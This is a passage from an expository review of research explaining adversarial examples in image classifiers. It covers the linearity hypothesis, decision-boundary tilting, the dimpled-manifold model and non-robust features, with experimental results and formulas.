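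Goodfellow and colleagues were too quick to take the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are nearly linear. For any smooth function, the gradient gives the direction of fastest increase over a sufficiently short step. A longer step in the same direction succeeds if the loss is high at the end of it, even if the loss curves sharply along the way. The error rates therefore show only that the gradient is a useful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that rotating the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produced adversarial examples, but this supports the same limited conclusion.

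Near-linearity also implies, more specifically, that each score will change by about the amount calculated from its gradient at the original image. Error rates cannot test this because they measure only how often the wrong class gets the highest score. After the one-step attack on MNIST, the maxout network still classified about one image in ten correctly, compared with about one in a thousand for the linear classifier. This hints that the linear approximation is less accurate for a deep network, but the difference could also arise because the maxout network's decision boundaries are further from the digits.

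Attackers can fool some models that are not linear, which weakens the claim that linearity is the primary cause. Goodfellow listed logistic regression and support vector machines, which fit the explanation well, but also decision trees. A decision tree gives the same answer throughout each region of the input space and changes abruptly at the borders, so its score has no slope along which small changes could add up. Either trees fail for a different reason, or a more general cause applies to all these models.

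### Class scores along a straight line

More direct evidence comes from a plot of a maxout network's ten class scores as an image of a handwritten 4 moves along the sign direction. The horizontal axis is ε, which takes both negative and positive values. The curves consist of long straight segments, which Goodfellow and colleagues call "conspicuously piecewise linear", whereas a highly nonlinear network would be expected to produce curves that wiggle. The network classifies the digit correctly only in a narrow range around the original image. Once a wrong class has the highest score, it keeps it over a wide range of ε, and the scores grow more extreme as the image becomes unrecognisable as a digit. Goodfellow published a similar plot for a picture of a car, running from −10 to 10 times the perturbation.

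These plots, like the stretched perturbations of 2013, are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, isolated pockets, because a line through such a pocket would soon leave the wrong class. The linear explanation predicts broad regions of adversarial examples.

The plots are weaker evidence that the network is nearly linear over the distance of an attack. Every maxout or ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores along any line consist of straight segments. The number of linear regions is also finite and each region is convex, so a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. This guarantees long straight stretches far from the data. The informative part of the plot is how much the slopes change over the short stretch between the original image and the usual ε.

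Testing along a single line also gives little information about the space around it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested many directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images from the test set. They searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary along random mixtures of these directions grew slowly and smoothly as they added more, and with an ordinarily trained network even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. They concluded that adversarial examples are not isolated. Their figures exclude the random directions, in some cases more than half, that left the permitted range of pixel values before reaching a boundary.

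The same result is hard to reconcile with a network that is simply linear around each image. With ten classes, a linear classifier has only nine differences between the correct template and the others, and a perturbation at right angles to all nine doesn't change the gap between the correct class's score and any other. Ignoring pixel limits, the search would find at most nine successful directions. Finding 50 implies that the gradient changes direction substantially within the region these small perturbations cover. Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature of the boundaries and found them flatter in adversarially trained networks, which are harder to fool.

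### Noise, averaging and generative training

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested several other explanations and simple remedies on MNIST, using the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. The baseline is the ordinary maxout network's error rate of 89.4%.

| Model under attack | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Maxout, trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel | 86.2% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
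| Twelve maxout networks averaged, perturbation designed against all twelve | 91.1% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged, perturbation designed against one of them | 87.9% |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% |

Training with noise tests whether networks fail merely because they have never seen slightly altered images. Noise with the same maximum size as the attack gave almost no protection, whereas training on adversarial perturbations reduced the error rate to 17.9%. The linear explanation predicts this because the effects of random noise on a score mostly cancel. Any other theory in which the harmful directions are rare predicts it too, so the experiment doesn't decide between the explanations. Szegedy and colleagues, who believed that adversarial examples lie in pockets, had already remarked that random sampling around an image is an inefficient way to find them.

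The twelve averaged networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data and the units temporarily switched off during training. Perturbations designed against just one of the twelve still caused an error rate of 87.9% in the whole group. Averaging should have cancelled out errors specific to each network, so the networks clearly share most of their weakness. This fits the claim that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. But all twelve had the same architecture and were trained on the same digits, so they could equally well be relying on the same fragile patterns in the data.

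To support the claim about shared weights, Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that every network trained by current methods resembles the linear classifier learned from the same training set. Because learning algorithms generalise, that classifier is much the same whichever sample of the data it is trained on, so the harmful directions are much the same too. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

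Goodfellow and his colleagues used a generative model to test the idea that classifiers fail because they learn only to tell classes apart and never learn what real digits look like. The model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), misclassifies only 0.88% of clean digits. Its classification procedure is differentiable, so they could attack it directly without adding a separate classifier. It did worse under attack than the ordinary maxout network. They acknowledged that some other form of generative training might still help, but in his Berkeley lecture Goodfellow gave a general reason to doubt it. Two models can assign almost identical probabilities to images as a whole and still disagree sharply about which class each image belongs to. Training that scores models by the probability they assign to images therefore does little to favor the one with sensible classes.

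These experiments rule out rival explanations, but that supports the claim that linearity is the primary cause only if no other explanations remain. At least two do. Boundary tilting and non-robust features had not yet been proposed as explanations in 2014, and both are compatible with every figure in the table.

### Confident answers on pure noise

The linear explanation also predicts that a nearly linear network should give confident answers to inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data in a favourable direction. Goodfellow and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 784 pixels, and counted an error whenever a model gave some digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression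 erred on 59.8%, and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, erred on none. On 1,000 noise images in the CIFAR-10 format, a convolutional maxout network erred 93.4% of the time.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, later proved a related theorem. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes. The proof uses the fact that the input, as it is scaled up, eventually enters a linear region and stays there. Within that region, the gaps between class scores grow linearly with distance from the origin, and softmax turns the growing gaps into near-certainty. The only condition is that no two classes have the same weights in that region. RBF networks instead approach equal probabilities for all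 classes. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and so limit how far an image can be scaled.

The noise test supports linearity more specifically than any other experiment of 2014, because it depends on how the scores grow and uses no gradient to search for errors. But confident errors on noise are a different failure, and they do not show that the network is too linear within a barely visible distance of a real digit. Each noise vector has an L2 length of about 28, the same as a completely white image, and about half its entries are negative, which real pixels cannot be. The error rate also does not track linearity in a simple way, since the only exactly linear model in the comparison made fewer confident errors than the maxout network. The scale of the scores and the form of the output also matter. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the maxout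 network's softmax with a separate sigmoid for each digit, which allows a network to reject all ten, the error rate fell from 98.35% to 68%.

Training also affects the two failures differently. The maxout network learned to reject Gaussian noise completely without losing accuracy on digits, but one gradient sign step from a noise image fooled it again. Goodfellow cited a network that labelled about 70% of noise samples as horses to argue that errors are everywhere rather than confined to small pockets. That is true of the input space as a whole, most of which looks like noise, but the puzzle about adversarial examples concerns the small part around real images.

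### The explanation in current research

In a 2017 talk, Goodfellow still attributed adversarial examples to excessive linearity, and in 2018 Galloway and colleagues described the link with linear behaviour as "a widely held belief". The linear explanation remains a common starting point. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) presents near-linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces as a primary factor in the vulnerability of networks, but measures how multi-step attacks progress and does not test the explanation.

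Researchers who study the cause of adversarial examples are more reserved. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the linear theory foundational but object that it does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps beat the one-step method. In an exactly linear model with two classes, recomputing the gradient after each step would gain nothing. With more classes it can help even if every score is linear, because the mixture of templates in the gradient changes as the image moves. Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed only that networks are nearly linear, so the strength of the objection depends on how much the extra steps help. Salvatore and colleagues see no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see none either,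 and propose that overlapping features inside the network are a major cause. The linear theory's emphasis on dimension has held up better. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that the same pictures become easier to attack at higher resolution, but they leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

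## The case that badly angled decision boundaries are the cause

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin agreed that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity causes them. They argued that a classifier is easy to fool when its decision boundary lies close to the data, and that a linear score does not by itself cause this. Two flat boundaries can separate the same classes equally well but lie at very different distances from the images because they cut through image space at different angles.

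The argument starts from how little of image space real images occupy. The pixels of a photograph or a handwritten digit vary together, so the images in a data set lie on or near a much thinner region called the data manifold, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. If a decision boundary crosses the sheet along a line, only the position of that line affects accuracy on points of the sheet. The boundary may stand upright on the sheet or lean until it lies almost flat against it. When it lies almost flat, most points on the sheet are a short step from the boundary, but the step leads off the sheet, where there are no training or test images. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is very unlikely to produce that step.

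### A linear classifier that only a visible change can fool

To show that linearity is not enough to cause adversarial examples, Tanay and Griffin created two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss, on 5,000 images of each class. It classified both the training images and new ones perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and roughly equal across the right half.

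An attacker who adds these weights to a black-sided image brightens the whole right half evenly. At the decision boundary that half is mid-grey, and a person would be undecided too. If the attacker keeps adding the weights, the right half turns white and the image truly belongs to the other class. Each of the 5,000 pixels on the right has to shift by half the brightness range before the predicted class changes. No small perturbation fools this classifier, even though it is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs.

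The counterexample is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' statement that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, but it refutes their stronger statement that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause them. Tanay and Griffin also reject the argument from dimension, because enlarging handwritten digits did not make the perturbations any less visible.

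Tanay and Griffin made the same kind of classifier fragile by replacing 5% of the images in both classes with pure noise. Nobody can tell which class a noise image came from, so the lowest achievable error rate is 2.5%. They trained two linear SVMs on these images. The one with regularisation got 2.2% of the training images wrong, kept nearly the same weights as before, and could still be fooled only by a conspicuous change. The one without regularisation fitted every training image, including the noise, and a barely visible, noise-like perturbation was enough to fool it.

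### The angle as a measure of strength

Tanay and Griffin evaluate a classifier by reflecting images across its decision boundary. Let c be the weight vector scaled to length 1, and let d(x) be the signed distance from image x to the boundary. The nearest point on the boundary is x − d(x)c. The mirror image, x − 2d(x)c, is the same distance from the boundary on the other side, and it is the closest image that the classifier assigns to the other class with equal confidence. In the half-noise problem, the mirror image of a black-sided picture is a white-sided picture with the same noise. Tanay and Griffin say that a classifier has no adversarial examples if reflection turns each class exactly into the other. Real data will rarely meet such a strict condition, so they also define a measure of how strong the adversarial examples are.

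Let i and j be the average images of the two classes, and let m be the mirror image of i. The strength is the angle whose tangent is

(distance from m to j) / (distance from m to i)

If m coincides with j, the strength is zero, because flipping the classifier's answer takes a change as large as the real difference between the classes. If m is very close to i, a tiny change flips the answer, and the strength approaches a right angle. For a boundary that passes through the midpoint between i and j, the strength equals θ, the angle between the learned weights and the weights of the nearest-centroid classifier, because the two distances are ‖j − i‖ sin θ and ‖j − i‖ cos θ.

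In 2018 Tanay and Griffin showed that the same angle determines the average distance from the images to the boundary. For two classes of equal size it is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

with misclassified images again counting as negative. At 60 degrees, the average image is half as far from the boundary as it could be. At 81 degrees, it is less than a sixth as far.

The angle measures strength only relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which can itself be easy to fool. For example, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard describe images of vertical and horizontal lines in which one class is also slightly brighter. If the lines are equally likely to appear in every position, the two average images differ only by a small uniform brightness, so the nearest-centroid classifier classifies images by the sum of their pixel values. A faint, even change in brightness fools it, even though its angle is zero by definition.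 Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that the nearest-centroid classifier can have adversarial examples, but their account does not explain them because the boundary is not tilted.

### How a boundary can tilt without losing accuracy

A boundary can tilt a long way and still classify almost every image as before, provided that it tilts towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Take two directions at right angles, u and z, and a classifier whose score is

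u cos θ + z sin θ

At θ = 0 the classifier uses only u. Suppose that the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance v₁ along u and v₂ along z. Tanay and Griffin show that when the angle increases from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of points that change class is

(1/π) [arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₁)]

In the paper's example, the variances are 1 and 10⁻⁶, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees. The square root of the variance ratio is 0.001, and the tangents of the two angles are 0.158 and 6.31. Multiplying each tangent by 0.001 gives 0.00016 and 0.00631. The arctangent of such a small number is almost equal to the number itself, so the tilt reclassifies about (0.00631 − 0.00016)/π, or 0.2%, of the points. With equal variances, the same rotation would reclassify 40% of them.

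The tilt helps an attacker much more than it hurts the classifier's accuracy. A point one unit out along u is 0.99 units from the boundary before the tilt and 0.16 units from it afterwards. The shortest path to the tilted boundary runs almost entirely along z. The data have a standard deviation of only 0.001 in that direction, so the path takes the point about 150 standard deviations away from where the data lie. A test set contains no points that far out along z, so the vulnerability doesn't show up in test accuracy.

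If the data do not vary along z, tilting the boundary by less than a right angle changes no classifications. So for any linear classifier on such data, there is another with the same accuracy and arbitrarily strong adversarial examples. This proves that fragile boundaries exist, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one.

### Overfitting, and the 3s and 7s again

Tanay and Griffin think the reason is overfitting. When regularisation is weak, training positions the boundary to fit a few odd images that would otherwise be misclassified. A classifier can fit them by putting large weights on directions of low variance, where many tiny differences happen to set those images apart.

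They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s with SVMs at seven levels of regularisation, each ten times weaker than the one before. The angle grew almost steadily from about 4 degrees (0.048 of a right angle) at the strongest level to about 83 degrees (0.92) at the weakest. According to the 2018 formula, the average distance to the boundary would have fallen to about an eighth of its maximum. As regularisation weakened, the weights went from resembling the average 3 minus the average 7, to other smooth patterns, to what looked like random noise. Test error was lowest at the middle level. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

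To see which directions the weights had tilted towards, Tanay and Griffin sorted the directions at right angles to the nearest-centroid weights by how much the training digits vary along them. High-variance directions dominated the weights at the three regularisation levels up to and including the most accurate. Low-variance directions became prominent at the three weakest levels. None of the classifiers tilted towards directions along which the digits don't vary at all, because a classifier can use a direction to fit an odd image only if the training images vary along it.

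These results led Tanay and Griffin to distinguish three types of adversarial example:

- **Type 0** affects the nearest-centroid classifier.
- **Type 1** affects classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier does. Some of this tilt is the price of accuracy.
- **Type 2** affects classifiers that tilt further than that. For each of them there is another linear classifier that is at least as accurate and harder to fool.

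For the 3s and 7s, the strongest regularisation resulted in type 0, the next three levels in type 1, and the three weakest in type 2. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from type 2 through some nonlinear equivalent of tilting, and that suitable regularisation might therefore fix the problem. Their evidence was that type 2 perturbations are faint and look like noise, as does the perturbation that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon. They did not measure any angle in a deep network.

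Tanay and Griffin also found that ordinary L2 regularisation stops working when the classifier does not operate on raw pixels. Rescaling each pixel to the same variance before training gave an SVM with only 1.2% test error, but its angle was 0.95 of a right angle. PCA whitening rotates the data to their main directions of variation and then gives every direction the same variance. It produced 1.5% test error and an angle that rounds to a full right angle. In both cases they had chosen the regularisation that gave the best accuracy.

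The failure follows from how rescaling changes the penalty. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction, whitening multiplies their values in that direction by 1,000. A weight of 1 on the rescaled value then has the effect of a weight of 1,000 on the original one, but the L2 penalty is still calculated from a weight of 1. Regularisation therefore no longer discourages tilting towards low-variance directions.

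The whitened classifier was an extreme case because rounding errors had left traces of variation in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them. A perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the answer. Even random noise would fool it, and Tanay and Griffin note that a lower limit on the variance before rescaling would avoid the problem. The general point matters more for deep networks, where most layers receive the output of earlier layers instead of pixels, so a penalty on those layers' weights does not directly limit how much the score changes with each pixel.

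### Do linear classifiers have a weaker form of the problem?

Tanay and Griffin argue that the linear case cannot explain adversarial examples in deep networks, because linear classifiers suffer from a weaker kind. The perturbations that fooled logistic regression on 3s and 7s are plainly visible. Tanay and Griffin think they look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, though Goodfellow and colleagues thought people would not readily connect them with the two digits. The perturbation that made a deep network misclassify a panda was invisible and had no recognisable content.

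This comparison changes the data set as well as the classifier. Karpathy's weakly regularised linear classifier worked on ImageNet photographs, as GoogLeNet did, and its fooling images looked almost unchanged. Its accuracy was very low, so many photographs may already have been close to a boundary. But Tanay and Griffin's least regularised SVMs also failed under faint, noise-like perturbations, one of them on data where the best possible error rate was 2.5%. Linear classifiers as a group therefore do not have a milder form of the problem, though well-regularised ones may. This favours the tilting account and counts against using the 3s and 7s to set linear classifiers apart.

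### Weights that training never changes

The tilting formula covers only linear classifiers. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the training images lie exactly in a flat subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the d-dimensional image space, and that training adjusts only the hidden units' weights.

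Gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weight vector by adding multiples of the training images to it. If all the training images lie in the subspace, so do all the changes. The part of the weight vector at right angles to the subspace therefore keeps the random values it had before training. This part has no effect on the unit's output for images in the subspace, but it can change the output once an attacker moves an image out of it.

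Melamed and colleagues show that, with standard starting weights, the part of the input gradient at right angles to the subspace very probably has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

where m is the number of hidden units and k the number that are active for the image. For digits that occupy 32 of 784 dimensions, with half the units active, this is about 0.49. If the gradient stayed constant, each unit of L2 distance would change the score by about half a point. The loss gives training little reason to raise a score that is already fairly high, so images near the boundary keep modest scores, and a perturbation much shorter than the image itself can reverse them.

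A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that the score keeps changing further along that direction. So Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single direction at right angles to the subspace can fool the network on any image in the subspace, where only the sign and length of the step depend on the image. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With 752 spare dimensions out of 784, the network can have at most three hidden units if the logarithm is natural. They call this condition a technical limitation of the proof, and the result about the gradient does not need it.

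Their experiments used somewhat larger networks, with three layers. One data set consisted of random points on a sphere with 28 dimensions inside a 784-dimensional space, and the other of MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a constant made the networks harder to fool with perturbations at right angles to the subspace and with unrestricted ones, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace. L2 regularisation should help in the same way, because it shrinks the leftover weights a little at every training step.

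This supports the view that boundaries come close to the data in directions where the data vary little or not at all, but the mechanism differs from the one Tanay and Griffin proposed. Overfitting tilts an SVM towards directions with a little variation, but not towards those with none. In the networks Melamed and colleagues studied, directions with no variation are vulnerable because training never changes the weights along them, whether or not the network overfits. Real images fall between these two cases. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST and 216 for 95% in CIFAR-10. The remaining directions contain the other 5%, so training does change the weights along them to some extent.

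Leftover weights also cannot explain transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random starting weights would have leftover weights in unrelated directions, which are almost at right angles in hundreds of dimensions. A perturbation that depended only on these weights should fool only the network it was made for. In 2013, some of Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations also fooled networks they had trained separately, so those perturbations must have depended on something else as well.

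### Boundaries that cling to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the idea to deep networks and curved manifolds. They claim that training has two phases. In a quick clinging phase, the decision boundary moves very close to the manifold that contains the images. In a slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow bulges that take it below one group of images and above the next, so that the images are on the correct side. They compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet that training hammers into shape, mostly by pushing it towards the manifold. They observed both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space.

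In this model, a boundary close to the data makes training easier. If the score changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, a shallow dimple is enough to put an image on the correct side, and the boundary need not bend sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. Shamir and colleagues therefore expect any limit on the steepness of the score to make a network harder to train and less accurate. Tanay and Griffin were more hopeful, since type 2 adversarial examples are by definition those a classifier can avoid without losing accuracy.

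The model may also explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. A perturbation that makes a network label a cat as guacamole moves the picture off the manifold, not towards photographs of guacamole, so it does not look green and mushy. Shamir and colleagues point out that a random direction at right angles to the difference between two photographs has thousands of tiny positive and negative entries. Their argument works only if the perturbation's direction is close to random, and a direction at right angles to the manifold need not be. They add that adversarial training deepens the dimples. The steepest direction then lies partly along the manifold, so perturbations against these networks should look somewhat like the target class.

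Paiton and colleagues also found that boundaries are close to ordinary images on CIFAR-10, but the fifty short routes to a wrong answer are hard to reconcile with a smooth boundary, because they require boundaries that bend considerably over short distances. The same study gives some evidence on overfitting. Paiton and colleagues compared two residual networks that differ in design and test accuracy, and found much the same distance to the boundary in both. Whether a network had undergone adversarial training mattered far more. If overfitting brought the boundary close, we would expect it to be further away in the network that generalises better. However, test accuracy is only a rough guide to overfitting, and they leave its relation to the boundary for future research.

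### Class regions that reach everywhere

Salvatore and colleagues explain the closeness of the boundary without any tilt. They propose that the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a class extends in so many directions that every image is near it. To sample such a region, they start from an image of random noise and change it by gradient steps until the network gives the class a probability above 90%. They repeat this many times and compute the participation ratio of the resulting images, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially.

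The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had class regions with lower ratios, though even the most resistant had a ratio of about 250. The class regions of an ordinary ImageNet network extended in more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

The high ratio is partly a result of the method. The starting images are random noise, which varies equally in every direction. If a class region is close to all of them, the gradient steps hardly change them, and the results keep almost all of that variation. A ratio near 3,072 may therefore show little more than that the region is close to the noise images, which is the fact that needs explaining. The link with resistance to attack is more informative because it comes from separate tests on real photographs,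 but it is a correlation and does not establish which property causes the other.

### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

One objection to explanations that depend on leaving the manifold is that some adversarial examples stay on it. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that found such examples, and conclude that leaving the manifold cannot be the full explanation. Shamir and colleagues cite the same study to defend these explanations. They say it showed that ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold, and that it classed the ones that stay as generalisation errors, meaning the kind of mistakes any imperfect classifier makes on realistic images.

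The two readings are compatible if adversarial examples have more than one cause. Experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggest that they do. Smaller starting weights protected networks against perturbations that left the data subspace but did almost nothing against those that stayed inside it. Tilting could contribute to vulnerability to both kinds of perturbation, because type 1 adversarial examples use directions in which the data vary considerably.

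How many adversarial examples count as being on the manifold also depends on how much of the data's variance the manifold must contain. For MNIST, Melamed and colleagues count 86 directions at a 90% threshold and 153 at 95%, so a perturbation along the hundredth direction is on the manifold only at the higher threshold.

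## The case that perturbations exploit real patterns in the data

Tanay and Griffin blamed fragile decision boundaries on overfitting, which better regularisation might fix. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that a classifier's weights point in vulnerable directions because those directions predict the label, even on new images. Training for accuracy alone favours any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. An attacker then reverses the patterns that need only a small change to the image.

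### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen in a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the d input features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean ηy and variance 1. With η = 0.03, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

With d = 10,000 such features, their average also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, which is only 6% of each feature's standard deviation, the mean becomes −0.03y and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically move the average by 0.0006 and leave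 accuracy almost unchanged.

The averaging classifier is linear and gives every feature the same weight. The attacker's perturbation also has the same value on every feature, so it is a multiple of the classifier's weight vector. That vector points along the line between the two class averages, so the decision boundary isn't tilted. No other rule predicts the label better from these features, and unlimited training data would lead to the same weights.

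The shift of 0.06 also equals the difference between the two class averages in each feature, so an attacked input from one class has the same distribution as an ordinary input from the other. Any classifier, linear or not, that uses only these features and gets 99.9% of ordinary inputs right must therefore get 99.9% of the attacked ones wrong.

### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and colleagues add one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, and a shift of 0.06 cannot turn a 1 into a −1. The averaging classifier is more accurate but almost always fails under attack, and no classifier can combine its accuracy with the robustness of the single-feature classifier.

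To see why, let a be a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its overall error rate is

δ = pa + (1 − p)b

The attack gives the weak features the distribution of the opposite class. An input whose strong feature is right now looks like an ordinary input from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier normally assigns such inputs to the opposite class, and gives the attacked input its correct label only with probability b. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong right with probability a. Its accuracy under attack is therefore

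pb + (1 − p)a ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

where the inequality holds because p is at least one half. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, and a classifier with 99.9% accuracy on at most 1.9%.

The training method determines whether a classifier favors accuracy on ordinary inputs or robustness to attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear SVM trained in the ordinary way classifies over 99% of ordinary inputs correctly but under 1% of attacked ones, if η is at least 4/√d (0.04 here). Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, and the resulting classifier is 95% accurate with or without the attack. It does this because an attacker subtracts the penalty ε‖w‖₁ from a linear classifier's score gap. A weak feature with weight v adds ηv to the gap on average, but the attacker can subtract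 2ηv.

They found a similar threshold in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training at ε = 0.2 used only the more strongly correlated ones. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the training digits from 98.4% to 94.1% without an attack and raised it from 13.7% to 76.1% under attack. The test results are harder to interpret because the adversarially trained classifier's listed accuracy is higher under attack (74.65%) than without one (70.05%). That is impossible against a worst-case attacker, who can leave an image unchanged. They also warn that some weak correlations arise by chance in a finite training set, so overfitting may account for part of the weight on weakly correlated pixels.

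Adversarial training also lowers the ordinary accuracy of deep networks. On CIFAR-10, training with an L∞ limit of 8/255 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. This is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because adversarial training might reduce accuracy for other reasons. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives another reason for caution: on a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, which does not happen on CIFAR-10. It takes experiments to determine whether real photographs contain patterns like the weak features.

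### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes labelled 1 and −1, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive.
- It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker changes each image, within a size limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible.
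- It is a useful, non-robust feature if the average is positive without the attacker and negative with one.

In the example with p = 0.95, an attacker who shifts the strong feature by 0.06 lowers its average from 0.9 to 0.84. The same shift to each weak feature lowers the average of their mean, rescaled to variance one, from 0.95 to −0.95. Training for accuracy alone does not favor the strong feature.

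### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features by training a network on nothing else that could help it. The experiment on CIFAR-10 had six steps:

1. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, in the ordinary way.
2. They chose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to the next one on the list.
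3. They perturbed the image towards that class with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a size limit. The limit was an L2 norm of 0.5, or about two brightness steps out of 255 if spread evenly over the image.
4. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class, so that a slightly altered dog might carry the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
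6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal. The new networks had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
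| Perturbed, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are more informative because guessing would be right only 10% of the time. In restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time if the original classes are the same size.

The result surprised people because the training images looked wrongly labelled. With the fixed rule, a person who learned from them would give every animal or vehicle the name of the next class and get the whole test wrong. The new network's answers matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible objects. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped the new network on ordinary photographs.

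A control experiment makes the result more convincing. When Ilyas and colleagues designed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, the new network matched the true labels only 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time. So not every small perturbation teaches a network to classify ordinary images. The original result also held on a newly collected version of the test set, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with the fixed rule. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that the features behind these perturbations are more than overfitted noise, because they help predict the labels of natural images even though people cannot recognise them.

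### A data set without the fragile features

If fragile features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues could not remove them directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x, they started from a randomly chosen other training image and changed it by gradient descent until the network's last hidden layer produced nearly the same activations for it as for x. They gave the resulting image x's label. This image should keep the features of x that the network used, while its other features come from the starting image and so carry no information about the label.

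They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without showing it any adversarial examples. As a control, they built a second data set with an ordinary network as the filter. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was:

| Training | No attack | L2 limit 0.25 | L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
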